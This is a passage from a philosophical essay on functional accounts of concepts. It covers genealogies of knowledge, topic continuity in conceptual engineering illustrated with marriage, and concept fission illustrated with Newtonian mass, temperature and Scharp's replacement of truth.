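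According to Queloz, Catherine Elgin objects that Hannon's view can be unjust, because the signs by which a society recognizes good informants may reflect its prejudices. The mathematician Ramanujan had no formal training, so his peers found it hard to recognize how much he knew. If knowing meant having the recognized signs, he would have known less than he did. Queloz thinks this objection works against Hannon because Hannon tends to treat a description of protoknowledge as a description of our own concept. On Craig's account, by contrast, objectivization has separated being right from being easy to recognize.

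Queloz's own account departs further from the functional criterion. He thinks useful concepts track features that are easy to detect and that usually, but not always, go with what people need. In our world, for example, people who can justify their beliefs are more often right than people who can't, so it makes sense to criticize someone who has no justification. In a world full of clairvoyants who are always right but have no idea why, our concept *unreasonable* would apply to them, because they cannot justify what they believe, and it would serve its function badly. Queloz expects such failures and does not think they count against the concept in our world.

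If he is right, step 2 of the schema is false. The function explains why people track certain features, but those features determine whether the concept applies, much as a frog's state correctly represents a lead pellet on Neander's theory. People who met the clairvoyants would have good reason to stop calling them unreasonable. They would be changing the concept so that it could serve its function again, not discovering that it had never applied to clairvoyants.

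### Whether origins bear on present content

Miranda Fricker uses Craig's state of nature to argue against the sceptic who says nobody knows anything. Inquirers needed to find people who knew, so a concept too demanding for anyone to satisfy would have been useless to them. As she acknowledges, this shows only what the concept must have been like originally. It may since have become more demanding. A general objection to genealogies is that even a true account of a concept's origin would not determine its present content. Craig's account, moreover, is largely fictional.

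Defenders reply that the story is not about the past. Queloz reads it as a model whose later stages are just less idealized. Craig adds needs one at a time to show what each contributes, but in reality they all operate together, and there may never have been a community that had protoknowledge without knowledge. Craig wrote in 2007 that the circumstances that favor forming the concept still exist. A traveler looking for someone who saw whether the last bus has gone is in much the same position as a villager worried about a tiger.

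The reply is a good answer to the charge of confusing origins with present content, but it changes the notion of function. If the needs are present ones, the model describes a causal role, and no history of selection picks out one contribution as *the* function. People today also need to close inquiries and decide when to act. Kusch and McKenna therefore doubt Craig's claim that protoknowledge is the core of the concept. They compare protoknowledge to *Homo erectus*, which would not be the essence of *Homo sapiens* even if it were still alive.

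If we have these needs now, it is also fair to ask why anyone should tell a story about them. Fricker thinks one could get the same explanation by starting from a paradigm case of the practice. In *When Genealogy is Called For* (2021), a chapter of his book, Queloz answers that this would miss important aspects of self-effacing practices such as truthfulness.

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, rejects the whole method. He denies that fictional models can show what a concept does for us or give us practical reasons to keep it, and argues that only the actual recent history of a practice can help. His demand for recent history resembles the modern-history account of functions, on which the function of a penguin's flippers is whatever recent selection favored them for. The demand has some force, because a model can show that a certain concept *would* meet a need without showing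 that ours does.

Kusch and McKenna answer that one can test a model by checking whether the concept it produces matches ours. The concept Craig's model produces matches ours in many respects, but he knew what philosophers had said about knowledge when he built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Kusch and McKenna mention other possible sources of evidence, including historical linguistics, anthropology and studies of how children come to understand knowledge. Craig's model would gain support if young children took Luigi's refusal to tell anyone where the body is to mean that he doesn't know. But if they said from the start that he knows, Queloz could reply that the stages were never meant to occur in order.

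## Whether sharing a function makes it the same concept

If Queloz is right, people who met the clairvoyants would have good reason to change their concept *unreasonable*. According to the change-of-subject objection, they would then be talking about something else. They had wondered whether clairvoyants are unreasonable, and adopting a new concept that excludes clairvoyants would not answer that question. Many philosophers reply that a revised concept is still the same concept, or still concerns the same topic, as long as it keeps its old function. Anyone who uses the functional criterion to revise a concept's extension needs a reply of this kind.

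### How a better concept might miss the question

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap recommended that philosophers replace inexact everyday concepts with more exact ones. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems about the everyday concepts. Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, traces the objection to Strawson's view that a philosopher is like a grammarian, who describes rules that speakers already follow. Conceptual engineers, as philosophers who want to improve concepts are now known, have a different aim, so the original objection need not trouble them.

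Most of them worry about a milder version, on which some revisions are acceptable and others go too far. Sally Haslanger, who has proposed new definitions of gender terms for feminist purposes, wrote in 2000 that such projects may answer questions nobody was asking. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, gives the objection this form:

1. To engineer a concept is to replace it with another.
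2. Replacing a concept changes the topic.
3. Changing the topic is bad.
4. Therefore conceptual engineering is bad.

In a stronger version of the argument, engineering a concept is impossible because it requires keeping the topic. Kocurek rejects step 2 of both versions. He distinguishes a conceptual tool from the role it fills, and holds that whether the topic survives depends on whether people replace the tool or the role, and on what they were discussing. Suppose a hospital that used to ask an unconscious patient's husband or wife for consent now asks the "registered partner". The hospital is still deciding whom to ask, but a historian of weddings who made the same switch might well have changed the topic.

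A word sometimes seems to keep its topic even when people start applying it differently. In the seventeenth century English speakers counted whales as fish, and until the thirteenth century they used "meat" for almost any solid food. Someone who called bread "meat" in 1200 was not disagreeing with us, but someone who called a whale a fish in 1650 seems to have made a mistake. Koch explains the difference without mentioning topics. On the Kripke-Putnam view, "fish" referred to a natural kind all along, and biologists discovered that whales do not belong to it, whereas the extension of "meat" simply changed. "Marriage" does not refer to a natural kind, although Haslanger has argued that terms like it may refer to social kinds in a similar way. Function is attractive here because it might connect a word's old uses to its new ones when no natural kind does.

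### Four versions of the functionalist reply

Haslanger takes a concept's function to be the role it plays in a society. She thinks this function is essential to a concept like *marriage*, though what falls under the concept may change. Michael Prinzing also thinks that a concept's function makes it the concept it is. He regards concepts as cognitive tools and asks what people have them for, rather than what someone uses one for on a given occasion.

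Amie Thomasson compares concepts to artifacts. She thinks a concept's proper function stays the same, where that function is roughly what the concept does best and the reason a culture has kept it. Jennifer Nado does not think a concept has any function essentially. A hammer is still a hammer when somebody uses it as a paperweight, and people can likewise use one concept for different purposes. On her view, any continuity lies in what people use a concept for, and they may have good reason to give up some of those uses.

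These versions answer different questions. Haslanger and Prinzing want to explain how a single concept can survive a change in its extension. Nado's view allows that people may keep a concept and stop using it for its old job, or give the job to a different concept. All four, however, rely on some of the following premises:

1. Concepts have functions.
2. The function of a given concept is definite enough to tell whether a revised concept has it too.
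3. If two concepts have the same function, they are the same concept, or concern the same topic.
4. The function is worth keeping.

The reply needs the last premise only if it is also meant to guide people who revise concepts. Herman Cappelen doubts the first premise because he sees no reason to think that concepts have central or proper functions. Simion and Kelp's historical account answers part of this doubt, but it doesn't single out one of a concept's past benefits as central, so the difficulty shifts to the second premise.

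### What is marriage for?

*How Not to Not Change the Subject*, a recent paper on Haslanger's account, describes three ways of being married. A couple are socially married if they conduct their private lives as people expect married couples to, legally married if they have the right documents, and religiously married if they have gone through the right ceremony. For a long time in the United States, couples who were married in one of these ways were usually married in the other two. Then people increasingly recognized same-sex couples as socially married, which put pressure on the law and the churches. In 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to let same-sex couples marry. Haslanger offers this as a simplified story and claims that the concept kept its function throughout.

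The paper describes that function in several ways: helping a society process information about couples' private lives, managing intimacy and childrearing, and capturing a specific relationship between two people. These descriptions are not equivalent. A couple who marry at 75 will probably not raise children, and "a specific relationship" might mean almost any relationship.

The function of classifying people as married can be described at three levels of generality. Most generally, it lets others know who has promised to look after whom. More specifically, it lets them know which two people have promised this as a romantic couple. More specifically still, it lets them know which man and woman have promised this as a couple who may have children together. When a clerk registered the marriage of a young man and woman in 1950, the entry did all three.

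Alternatively, the concept may have several functions. Suppose courts use it to determine who inherits from whom, possible suitors use it to tell who already has a partner, and registrars use it to identify the one person besides the mother who is a newborn's parent. A defender of the functional criterion then has to say whether a union must serve all of these functions or only some. The table applies both kinds of description to five unions whose members have all promised to look after each other. The three partners are romantically involved with one another, and the sisters are not.

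| Job of the concept | Man and woman, 30 | Man and woman, 75 | Two women, 30 | Three partners, 30 | Two sisters, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: who looks after whom | In | In | In | In | In |
| Middle: which two do so as a romantic couple | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| Narrow: which man and woman do so as a couple who may have children | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Inheritance, partners and parents: all three | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
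| Inheritance, partners and parents: at least two | In | In | In | In | Out |

The union of the three partners does not serve the function concerning parents, because the concept would not identify *one* other parent. If serving a single function were enough, all five unions would be marriages.

An indefinite function can make a concept's extension indefinite. More than one description of the concept's job may fit the evidence about why people have it, and the functional criterion yields an extension for each description. A thing definitely falls under the concept if it is in all of these extensions, and definitely does not if it is in none of them. Otherwise the criterion gives no answer. If all five rows of the table fit the evidence, only the young man and woman are definitely married, and the criterion gives no answer about the other unions.

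### Ways to narrow the choice

The paradigm cases rule out some rows. People have long counted couples who marry at 75 as married, so a description that excludes them is probably wrong. The two women count as married under every remaining description, and only the three partners and the sisters are undecided.

An opponent of same-sex marriage can restore the uncertainty by proposing that the concept's function is to identify a man and a woman who live as a romantic couple. This includes the elderly couple and excludes the two women. But he needs an independent reason to include "a man and a woman", just as additions to the function of a signature need one. He might claim that every such union, even a childless one, encourages other men and women to marry before they have children, and that communities kept the concept because of this effect. He would need historical evidence for this.

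Thomasson suggests asking what people could not do as well without the concept. Wills can settle who inherits, so by this test perhaps inheritance is not what marriage is for. The test is useful, but its result depends on what other concepts and institutions a society has. If the invention of wills narrowed the function of *marriage*, then by the functional criterion a change in inheritance law might have caused some unions to stop being marriages.

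One can also choose a description to suit a present purpose. A hospital that needs to know whom to call has no reason to care whether two people are a romantic couple, but a matchmaker does. Their purposes give them clear but different answers. Unless one purpose takes priority, this difference is a reason to split the concept rather than a basis for saying what it has applied to so far.

Prinzing recognizes that *marriage* may have several functions, and he takes lasting disagreement about a concept's function as evidence that the parties are using different concepts. This is consistent, but it is awkward in a reply to the change-of-subject objection. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage have disagreed for decades about what marriage is for. If that means they had different concepts, they were discussing different subjects even before anyone revised either concept.

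### The same function with a different extension

*How Not to Not Change the Subject* raises a problem for Haslanger that would remain even if everyone agreed on the function. It argues roughly as follows:

1. A concept's function determines what falls under it.
2. *Marriage* had the same function before and after 2015, for example to capture an intimate relationship between two people.
3. Same-sex couples already had such relationships before 2015.
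4. Therefore they already fell under the concept.

But in states that did not allow same-sex marriage, it was true to say that two women could not marry. The paper concludes that the function must have changed in 2015, so by Haslanger's own standard Americans replaced the concept. To fix this, the paper borrows Thomasson's notion of a proper function and adds that a concept can also have accidental functions. The proper function of *marriage* was to capture a relationship between two people. Excluding same-sex couples was an accidental function, so losing it did not make *marriage* a different concept.

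The repair does not seem to explain much. "Excludes same-sex couples" describes the old extension, and one could describe any other change of extension as the loss of an accidental function in the same way. The repair also assumes that we already know which function is proper, but opponents of same-sex marriage would have said that the proper function was to unite a man and a woman.

Haslanger could instead deny that the function determines the extension. The paper asks why the concept would have excluded same-sex couples if not because of its function. Prejudice and old statutes could explain the exclusion, just as a shortage of steel could explain why a knife's blade is too short. On this view, the concept served its function poorly before 2015, and that function gave Americans a reason to change who could marry but did not make anyone legally married before the change.

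This seems to be Haslanger's best reply, but a defender of the functional criterion cannot use it. By that criterion, if the function of *marriage* already required including same-sex couples, they were married all along. Someone who holds that the function stayed the same while the extension changed must either say that something else changed, such as the circumstances in which the concept serves its function, or give up the claim that function determines extension. So a functional account of what makes *marriage* the same concept does not automatically support a functional account of what it applies to.

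### Whether the same function is enough

In 2005 Britain introduced civil partnerships, which gave same-sex couples nearly all the legal rights of marriage. Many campaigners still wanted marriage, and few people thought the two concepts were the same. A functionalist can answer that marriage also confers a public standing that civil partnership did not fully provide. This is plausible, but the functionalist has described the function more narrowly only after meeting a counterexample, and must again choose how specifically to describe it.

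Jared Riggs argues that sharing a function is not necessary either. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) report in *Conceptual Engineering* that he imagines a community whose concept of marriage is psychologically identical to ours but has persisted because of quite different effects. On a historical account of function, the community's members do not have our concept, which is hard to believe. The same difficulty arises if a concept's function is its contribution to a larger system.

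Riggs also doubts that functions explain what people are doing when they argue about how to use a word. Suppose a couple disagree about whether an emotional affair counts as cheating. Some philosophers think they disagree about which concept should fill the functional role of *cheating*. Riggs replies that people usually have no idea why a concept persists or what system it belongs to, and that they cannot disagree about something on which they have no views. His objection seems right about these two notions of function. But the couple may have views about why cheating matters, for example that it undermines a special relationship, and Köhler and Veluwenkamp base their own account on judgments of this kind.

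Cappelen tests for continuity with reports rather than functions. Roughly, a revised word keeps its topic if people can use it to report what earlier speakers said with the old one. We can say that someone's grandmother thought marriage was hard work, even if she would not have counted two women as married. Delia Belleri objects that such judgments are unstable. A United Nations definition of torture covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish, while a United States Department of Justice definition required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant bodily function. If a prisoner's organs fail, both institutions can report that he was tortured, and they seem to agree. If he suffers severely but recovers completely, they give opposite reports. Whether they mean the same thing by "torture" seems to depend on how precise one needs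 to be.

Koch thinks neither test sets a limit that people revising a concept have to respect. He imagines that two philosophers, Andy and David, persuade their community to count information stored on external devices, such as notebooks, as belief. Then Susan persuades everybody of a theory of concepts on which the community replaced its old concept instead of revising it. Her discovery gives nobody a reason to go back to the old concept. Koch also denies that people need a new word whenever a concept's function changes. Keeping the old word may cause confusion, but it may also draw attention to something people used to overlook.

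This is a strong argument about whether to adopt a new concept, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether an old claim was true. If Susan is right, a person who once denied that notebooks contain beliefs was not mistaken, using the old sense of "belief", however good the reasons for adopting the new sense. The functional criterion is meant to determine what a concept applies to, so it needs an account of when the old question and the new answer involve the same concept.

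### Continuity for some purposes

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, propose that the standard of continuity should vary with the interests of the people in a conversation. They consider several respects in which a revised word may continue its old use:

- **Communication:** whether people still understand each other, avoid merely verbal disputes and can report what earlier speakers said.
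- **Representation:** whether the word applies to much the same things and still lets people talk about what mattered to them.
- **Inference:** whether people can still draw the conclusions they used to draw.

The interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each kind of continuity matters and how much is enough for the topic to stay the same. After 2015, an American who learns that a man is married can still infer that there is someone to call in an emergency, but can no longer infer that he has a wife. Nurses talking to each other may therefore be right to say that the topic has stayed the same, while demographers discussing births may be wrong to say so.

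This fits the hospital and the historian of weddings rather well. However, McPherson and Plunkett are recommending a way to use the phrase "topic continuity", not describing what makes a concept the same. A functionalist could accept their recommendation and still hold that *marriage* is one concept throughout. McPherson and Plunkett consider making function the only standard, but they prefer a phrase that can also cover the other things people reasonably care about.

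One objection to McPherson and Plunkett's proposal is that it gives too much power to people with bad interests. An opponent of same-sex marriage might insist on keeping the inference from "married" to "married to someone of the opposite sex", and so help make it true in that conversation that the reform changes the topic. McPherson and Plunkett accept this kind of result, but answer that continuity is only one consideration and that a revision may be right even if it changes the topic. The answer is reasonable, but it means that "You have changed the subject" is often a weak criticism even when true.

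### Whose purposes count

A function may not be worth keeping, as in the case of merchants who insist on ink to keep out people who cannot write. Under the old common law, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married. If this partly explains why lawmakers kept the concept of marriage, people who revised it to end the practice had no reason to preserve that part of its function. Koch notes more generally that concepts may have helped to sustain oppression or held back science, and that people may also give a concept new functions. Several functionalists agree. Prinzing writes that a change of subject is sometimes exactly what we need, and Thomasson recommends asking which functions a concept *should* serve.

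Choosing among functions raises what Queloz calls the authority problem, the problem of explaining to people why they should let a new or revised concept guide what they think and do. He argues that being more consistent or precise is not enough. Suppose a revised concept of a person were more consistent than ours but allowed people to kill infants. Its consistency would give us little reason to adopt it. He therefore relates functions to concerns, such as people's needs, interests and projects. A concept has the function of producing an effect, relative to a concern, if:

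1. its users now have that concern;
2. in favorable circumstances, applying the concept produces the effect;
3. in favorable circumstances, the effect helps to satisfy the concern.

Queloz counts only concerns that the users would endorse on reflection. So someone who cares about having a partner at their bedside in an emergency has their own reason to accept a concept of marriage that helps hospital staff know whom to call.

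Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that people's concerns may be bad, even after they reflect on them. They imagine a community that has decisive reason to extend the concept of marriage to same-sex couples, although the change would serve no concern of one group within it. They think the community should extend the concept anyway, because what matters is whether people have good reason to use it, even if some of them can't see that reason. They therefore define a concept's *normative function* as an effect of applying it that gives its users a normative reason to have it. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favor of something, and it may be moral, practical or intellectual.

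On a historical account, one can discover a concept's function first and then ask whether that function is good and gives people reason to use the concept. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reverse this order, since they need to know what is good about a concept's effects before they can say what its normative function is. They compare designing a concept to designing a knife. A knife may be mainly for cutting food, but its maker should also consider safety and must not use toxic materials. Similarly, the most important normative function should guide how people revise a concept, but other considerations may limit the result. If several functions are equally important, people should try to serve them all, perhaps with more than one version of the concept.

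Köhler and Veluwenkamp claim that their account also answers the change-of-subject objection, because a revision that keeps a concept's normative function keeps what mattered about it. They think this makes them immune to Riggs's criticism. But they allow that a concept's most important function can vary between groups. If marriage mattered in one community because it protected widows and in another because it gave children a second parent, the two communities' concepts could be psychologically identical and still differ in normative function, and Riggs's case would arise again. They could reply that only continuity in what matters is worth caring about. This seems right for someone deciding how to revise a concept, but they would no longer be explaining when two communities have the same concept.

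Köhler and Veluwenkamp's dispute with Queloz depends partly on what reasons are. If a person has a reason to adopt a concept only when it serves something she already cares about, the two accounts pick out the same functions. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reject this view of reasons because some people have perverse aims. Queloz also argues from respect for people's autonomy. Reasonable people disagree about values, and reformers who cannot offer them reasons they could accept may have to resort to manipulation or force.

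Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that a government does not have to justify each tax to every taxpayer on that taxpayer's own terms, as long as it can justify its procedure for setting taxes. This answer works well for legal marriage, where courts and legislatures decide. It is less convincing for the everyday concept, because no accepted procedure settles whether people should think of their neighbors as married.

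Normative functions also do not make it easier to agree on what marriage is for. Someone who thinks its point is to support committed couples and someone who thinks it is to unite men and women each believe they have the better reasons. Köhler and Veluwenkamp would have them settle this by ordinary moral argument. If they succeed, they will know whether to include same-sex couples, but the concept's function will not have been independent evidence for the answer. If they instead look for a description of the function that both already accept, such as telling others who has promised to look after whom, it will probably be general enough to include the two sisters as well.

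## When one concept splits into several successors

Köhler and Veluwenkamp allow that a concept with several important functions may need more than one version to keep serving them all. Concept fission is the splitting of one concept into successors with different extensions. Part of the trouble with *marriage* was how generally to describe its function, but *mass* split even though physicists could state its functions exactly, in equations.

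### Three heirs of Newton's "mass"

In Newton's physics every body has a single mass, which is useful in several ways. All observers agree on it, however the body is moving. Multiplying it by the body's velocity gives the momentum, and dividing a force by it gives the acceleration the force produces. The masses inside a sealed box always add up to the same total.

These principles cannot all be true. In *Replacing Truth*, Kevin Scharp (2010) picks out two that conflict. The first is that a body's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity. The second is that its mass is the same in all reference frames, that is, for all observers however they are moving. Together they imply that momentum divided by velocity is the same in all frames, but according to relativity it is not.

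Suppose a body has a mass *m* of 1 kg when it is at rest, and now moves at *v* = 0.6*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. In relativity its momentum is γ*mv*, where

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) = 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

Momentum divided by velocity is therefore γ*m*, or 1.25 kg. Force is the rate at which momentum changes. A push in the direction of motion increases γ as well as *v*, and force divided by acceleration comes to γ³*m*, or about 1.95 kg. (A sideways push leaves γ as it is, so the result is only 1.25 kg.)

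| Successor | Value at 0.6*c* | Job of Newton's "mass" that it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | 1 kg | Gives a body one number on which all observers agree |
| Relativistic mass (momentum ÷ velocity) | 1.25 kg | Gives the momentum at a known velocity, and keeps the same total in a sealed box |
| Force ÷ acceleration along the motion | about 1.95 kg | Tells how hard one must push to speed the body up |

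If two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, collide head-on at 0.6*c*, stick together and lose no energy, the lump they form is at rest and has a rest mass of 2.5 kg. The rest masses add up to 2 kg before the collision. The relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg both before and after.

Newton had no reason to separate these quantities, because even for the earth, which circles the sun at about 30 kilometers per second, the largest and smallest differ by only about 15 parts in a billion. Physicists before Einstein were in much the same position as Waismann's English speakers, who had never had to choose among the features of cats.

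Under the functional criterion, "mass" applies to whatever does the old concept's job. At 0.6*c* each of the three quantities still does one of the old jobs that the other two no longer do, so we can use the criterion to choose between them only after ranking the jobs. A grocer who weighs flour wants a number that stays with the flour wherever it goes. An engineer designing a particle accelerator also needs to know how hard to push the particles. A ranking is hard to derive from the concept's history, because for centuries one number did all the jobs. Millikan could ask which property explained the frog's success, but weighing flour and predicting orbits were both successes, and they relied on different jobs.

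### What Newton's word referred to

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, without fully denoting either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim less sweeping than Kripke's argument about "plus", since it concerns only certain words in certain theories.

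Field later restated the case for indeterminacy in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), using the phrase "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. They did not distinguish mass from weight, and the two go together almost perfectly near the earth's surface, so their usage favored neither. No third relation is a better candidate for what the phrase stood for. If it stood for nothing, nobody before Newton said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe. Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" both relations. Suppose a 3 kg rock lies on the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, and a 1 kg rock lies on the earth. The moon rock has more mass but only half the weight, so there is no fact about whether it is heavier in the old sense. A 7 kg moon rock would have more of both, so it would definitely be heavier.

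Under Field's rule for partially denoting words, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. An admissible reading gives "mass" one of the quantities it partially denotes and keeps to it throughout the sentence. The table applies the rule to sentences that a Newtonian might have accepted or rejected, where "the body" is the one moving at 0.6*c*.

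| Sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
| The body's mass is at least 1 kg | True | True | True |
| A body's mass is the same in every reference frame | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame, *and* momentum is mass times velocity | False | False | False |
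| Force is always mass times acceleration | False | False | False |

On this account, Newton's principles about frames and momentum are each neither true nor false, but someone who asserts both says something false. This seems right, because relativity shows that the two can't both hold, and Newton's usage doesn't determine which one was mistaken.

The rule works less well for exact figures. If a cannonball has a rest mass of exactly 10 kg, then while it is in flight the sentence "its mass is exactly 10 kg" is neither true nor false. Statements with an ordinary margin of error avoid this problem. A more serious worry is that the results depend on which readings count. If "mass" also partially denoted force divided by acceleration along the motion, "the body's mass is below 1.5 kg" would change from true to neither true nor false. One reason to exclude this quantity is that it serves fewer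 of the old concept's functions, but then the list of candidates already depends on a judgment about what those functions were.

Not every imprecise concept has this problem. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) grants that nothing decides exactly which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this does not normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. If a single quantity had satisfied all of Newton's principles, "mass" would have referred to that quantity whichever of the principles defined it.

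Someone may insist that Newton's word "mass" definitely referred to one of the quantities and that nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson takes this view of vague words such as "rich". On his view, either Joe is rich or he is not, and whichever it is, that is a fact. Field finds this incredible, and answers that scientists need to distinguish a hidden fact from the absence of a fact. Lorentz and Einstein, for example, agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was anything to verify. Their disagreement shows that the distinction makes sense, but it doesn't show whether there is a hidden fact about what "mass" referred to or no fact at all. To settle that, Field has to rely on how little in the old usage could have singled out one quantity.

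Steve Leeds accepts that words in earlier theories were indeterminate but denies that it makes sense to say this of our own, partly because "'mass' refers to mass and to nothing else" seems true whenever we say it. Field agrees that the sentence is true, but thinks that "refers" is indeterminate too and changes along with "mass" from one reading to the next. A Newtonian could therefore have said the sentence truly without learning that the concept of mass would later split. Field suspects that some of our own terms are also indeterminate, including those for fields in our current theory of gravity, which physicists expect to replace.

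### The meaning physicists kept

For much of the twentieth century, many textbooks taught that a body's mass increases with its speed, meaning its relativistic mass. Later textbooks largely dropped that quantity, and physicists today usually use "mass" to mean rest mass. They lost little, because relativistic mass is just a body's total energy divided by *c*², so they could talk about energy instead. They had no such substitute for rest mass, which they use to tell one kind of particle from another. Force divided by acceleration was always a weak candidate for the meaning of "mass", since its value depends on the direction of the force.

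How much people need the old word for a successor may thus depend on what other concepts they have, just as the invention of wills may have affected what marriage was for. A physicist of 1950 who said that our moving body had a mass of 1.25 kg, and one who says today that its mass is 1 kg, would predict the same momentum and path. They have chosen to use the word "mass" differently, and it is hard to believe that one of them has discovered something about mass that the other missed.

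Armstrong, in his conversation with Filan, denied that there were really several possible ways to extend mass and energy into relativity. He added that there might seem to be only one way because physicists had discarded the alternatives. The second remark fits the history of "mass" better.

### Felt warmth and an airplane over an island

Armstrong gives *temperature* as an example of a concept with two direct descendants. One is the physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, where entropy is roughly a measure of microscopic disorder. The other is how warm something feels, which neuroscience studies. A steel bench and a wooden bench left in a park overnight have the same physical temperature, but the steel one feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Someone who has never heard of entropy and says the steel bench is colder is right about how it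 feels but wrong about its physical temperature.

Few people feel any need to choose between the physical quantity and the felt one, because their uses rarely conflict. People use the first to judge whether a pond will freeze and the second to decide what to wear. A few extra words are enough to distinguish them, as when a weather forecaster reports that it is two degrees but feels like minus five.

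People may also make a choice without noticing it. In 1982 Mark Wilson imagined an isolated tribe, the Druids, who had never seen an airplane. If they first see one in the air, they call it a bird, and when it lands they conclude that some birds are not alive. If they first find one on the ground, they do not call it a bird. In both cases they believe they are using the word as they always have. Their earlier uses of the word fit both choices, because every flying thing they had called a bird was an animal.

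By the functional criterion, one of the two tribes may have made a mistake. If the islanders kept the concept of a bird because it helped hunters identify what they could shoot and eat, an airplane is not a bird, but it is one if they kept the concept because it helped them watch for things that might fall on their roofs. Where they first came across an airplane is irrelevant to both functions.

### Two concepts in place of truth

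The published version of *Replacing Truth* appeared in 2013. In it, Scharp argues that truth is an inconsistent concept and proposes that theorists replace it, for certain purposes, with two others. The trouble comes from two rules that almost everyone accepts, which Matti Eklund sets out in a paper for a symposium on the book. From any sentence *p* one may infer that *p* is true, and from the claim that *p* is true one may infer *p*. Let L be the sentence "L is not true." Then:

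1. Suppose L is true. By the second rule, L is not true. The supposition refutes itself, so L is not true.
2. But that is what L says. By the first rule, L is true.

Scharp replaces truth with two successors, each of which keeps one of its rules. From *p* one may infer that *p* is *ascending true*, and from the claim that *p* is *descending true* one may infer *p*. Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true." If D were descending true, D would follow, and so D would not be descending true. D is therefore not descending true. This conclusion is D itself, but one cannot infer from it that D is descending true, because only ascending truth obeys the rule needed for that step. According to Scharp's *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, the resulting theory agrees with traditional semantics wherever the latter gave coherent results, much as relativity agrees closely with Newton's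 theory at low speeds.

Ranking the jobs helped with mass, but it doesn't help with truth. Suppose a juror says that everything the witness said is true. She has inferred from the witness's claims that they are true, and a second juror who trusts her can infer the claims from their truth. Passing on information this way takes both rules, so neither successor can do the whole job alone. The two concepts agree on sentences that cause no paradox, so the jurors will not notice the difference.

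In the 2010 draft, Scharp compares replacement with two other policies for someone who finds that a concept is inconsistent. One is to reinterpret the concept, so that the person meant something consistent all along. He thinks this would sometimes force strange and uncharitable readings of what they said. The other is to contain the problem by not applying the concept where its principles conflict, but with "true" it is often impossible to tell where they do. "Most of what the mayor said yesterday is true" sounds harmless, but it may be paradoxical if the mayor said something about that sentence. Scharp accepts containment as a stopgap while people work out a replacement. He says very little about how to choose one, except that it involves weighing things that are hard to quantify, such as simplicity and charity.

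He also suspects that many of our concepts, perhaps most, are inconsistent in ways nobody has discovered. He describes a people with two tests for whether one thing is "up above" another. When they can see both things at once, they go by how they look. Otherwise they ask whether the line between the things is parallel to a fixed direction, and which is farther from the ground. The tests agree if their country is flat, but if it covers part of a sphere, they conflict far from the place used to set the fixed direction. These people could not discover the conflict by thinking harder about what "up above" means, because it depends on the shape of their planet.

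### Which successor gets the old word

People who ask this may want to know what old sentences meant or how to use the word from now on. An answer that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

A defender of the functional criterion will naturally give the word to the successor that serves the most important function. This works well for future use, as it has for "mass", because it keeps a familiar word where people need it most. The defender must still argue for which function matters most, and the answer may change when other concepts come to serve some of those functions. The criterion is less plausible as an account of past use, since it implies that the textbooks on relativistic mass made false statements merely because their authors ranked the functions differently.

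Giving the word to the successor that stays closest to past verdicts avoids a dispute about what the concept is for only if those verdicts favor one candidate. Often they fit the candidates equally well, which is why the question arose. The islanders' verdicts, for example, do not favor either meaning of "bird". For "mass", someone has to decide how much weight to give each of Newton's principles. Observers agree on rest mass, but its total in a sealed box can change. The total relativistic mass in the box stays constant, but observers disagree about how much there is. Anyone who chooses rest mass because agreement between observers was more central to the concept is ranking the jobs the concept did.

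If both successors keep the word, nobody has to decide which has the better claim to it. Field takes this view of past sentences, which implies that some of them are neither true nor false. New sentences become ambiguous, but a speaker can usually fix that by adding an adjective. Ambiguity in rules is harder to fix. If a treaty limits a projectile's mass to 1.1 kg without specifying which mass, our moving body neither clearly complies with the limit nor clearly breaks it. An inspector must still decide whether it complies, just as a hospital must decide whether a patient has died and a court must decide who a child's parents are.

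Giving the word to neither successor removes the ambiguity. Thomas Kuhn held that Einstein's concept of mass does not refer to what Newton's did, although the two share a name. But if Newton's word referred to nothing in Einstein's world, it is hard to explain how Newton used it to say so much that was true. Dropping a word in future also cuts people off from what they have already written with it. Scharp reduces this loss by limiting the policy. *Conceptual Marxism and Truth* (2019) interprets him as recommending that people replace both the concept of truth and the word "true", at least where they can formulate paradoxical sentences. In his draft, he says that he is not asking people to stop using the word, since the risk is negligible for most purposes. The two descriptions are compatible if only people who theorize about language and reasoning have to give it up.

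The remaining answer leaves the decision to later usage. Jackman (2005) defends the view, in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, that what people meant may depend on developments settled only after they spoke. On this view, if the islanders come to call airplanes birds, their word already included airplanes before any had arrived. Jackman argues in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* that we already credit past speakers with more definite meanings than their usage up to that time could support. So either later usage contributes to those meanings or use does not determine meaning, and he prefers the first conclusion. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) argues more cautiously that the view can be true of some natural kind terms.

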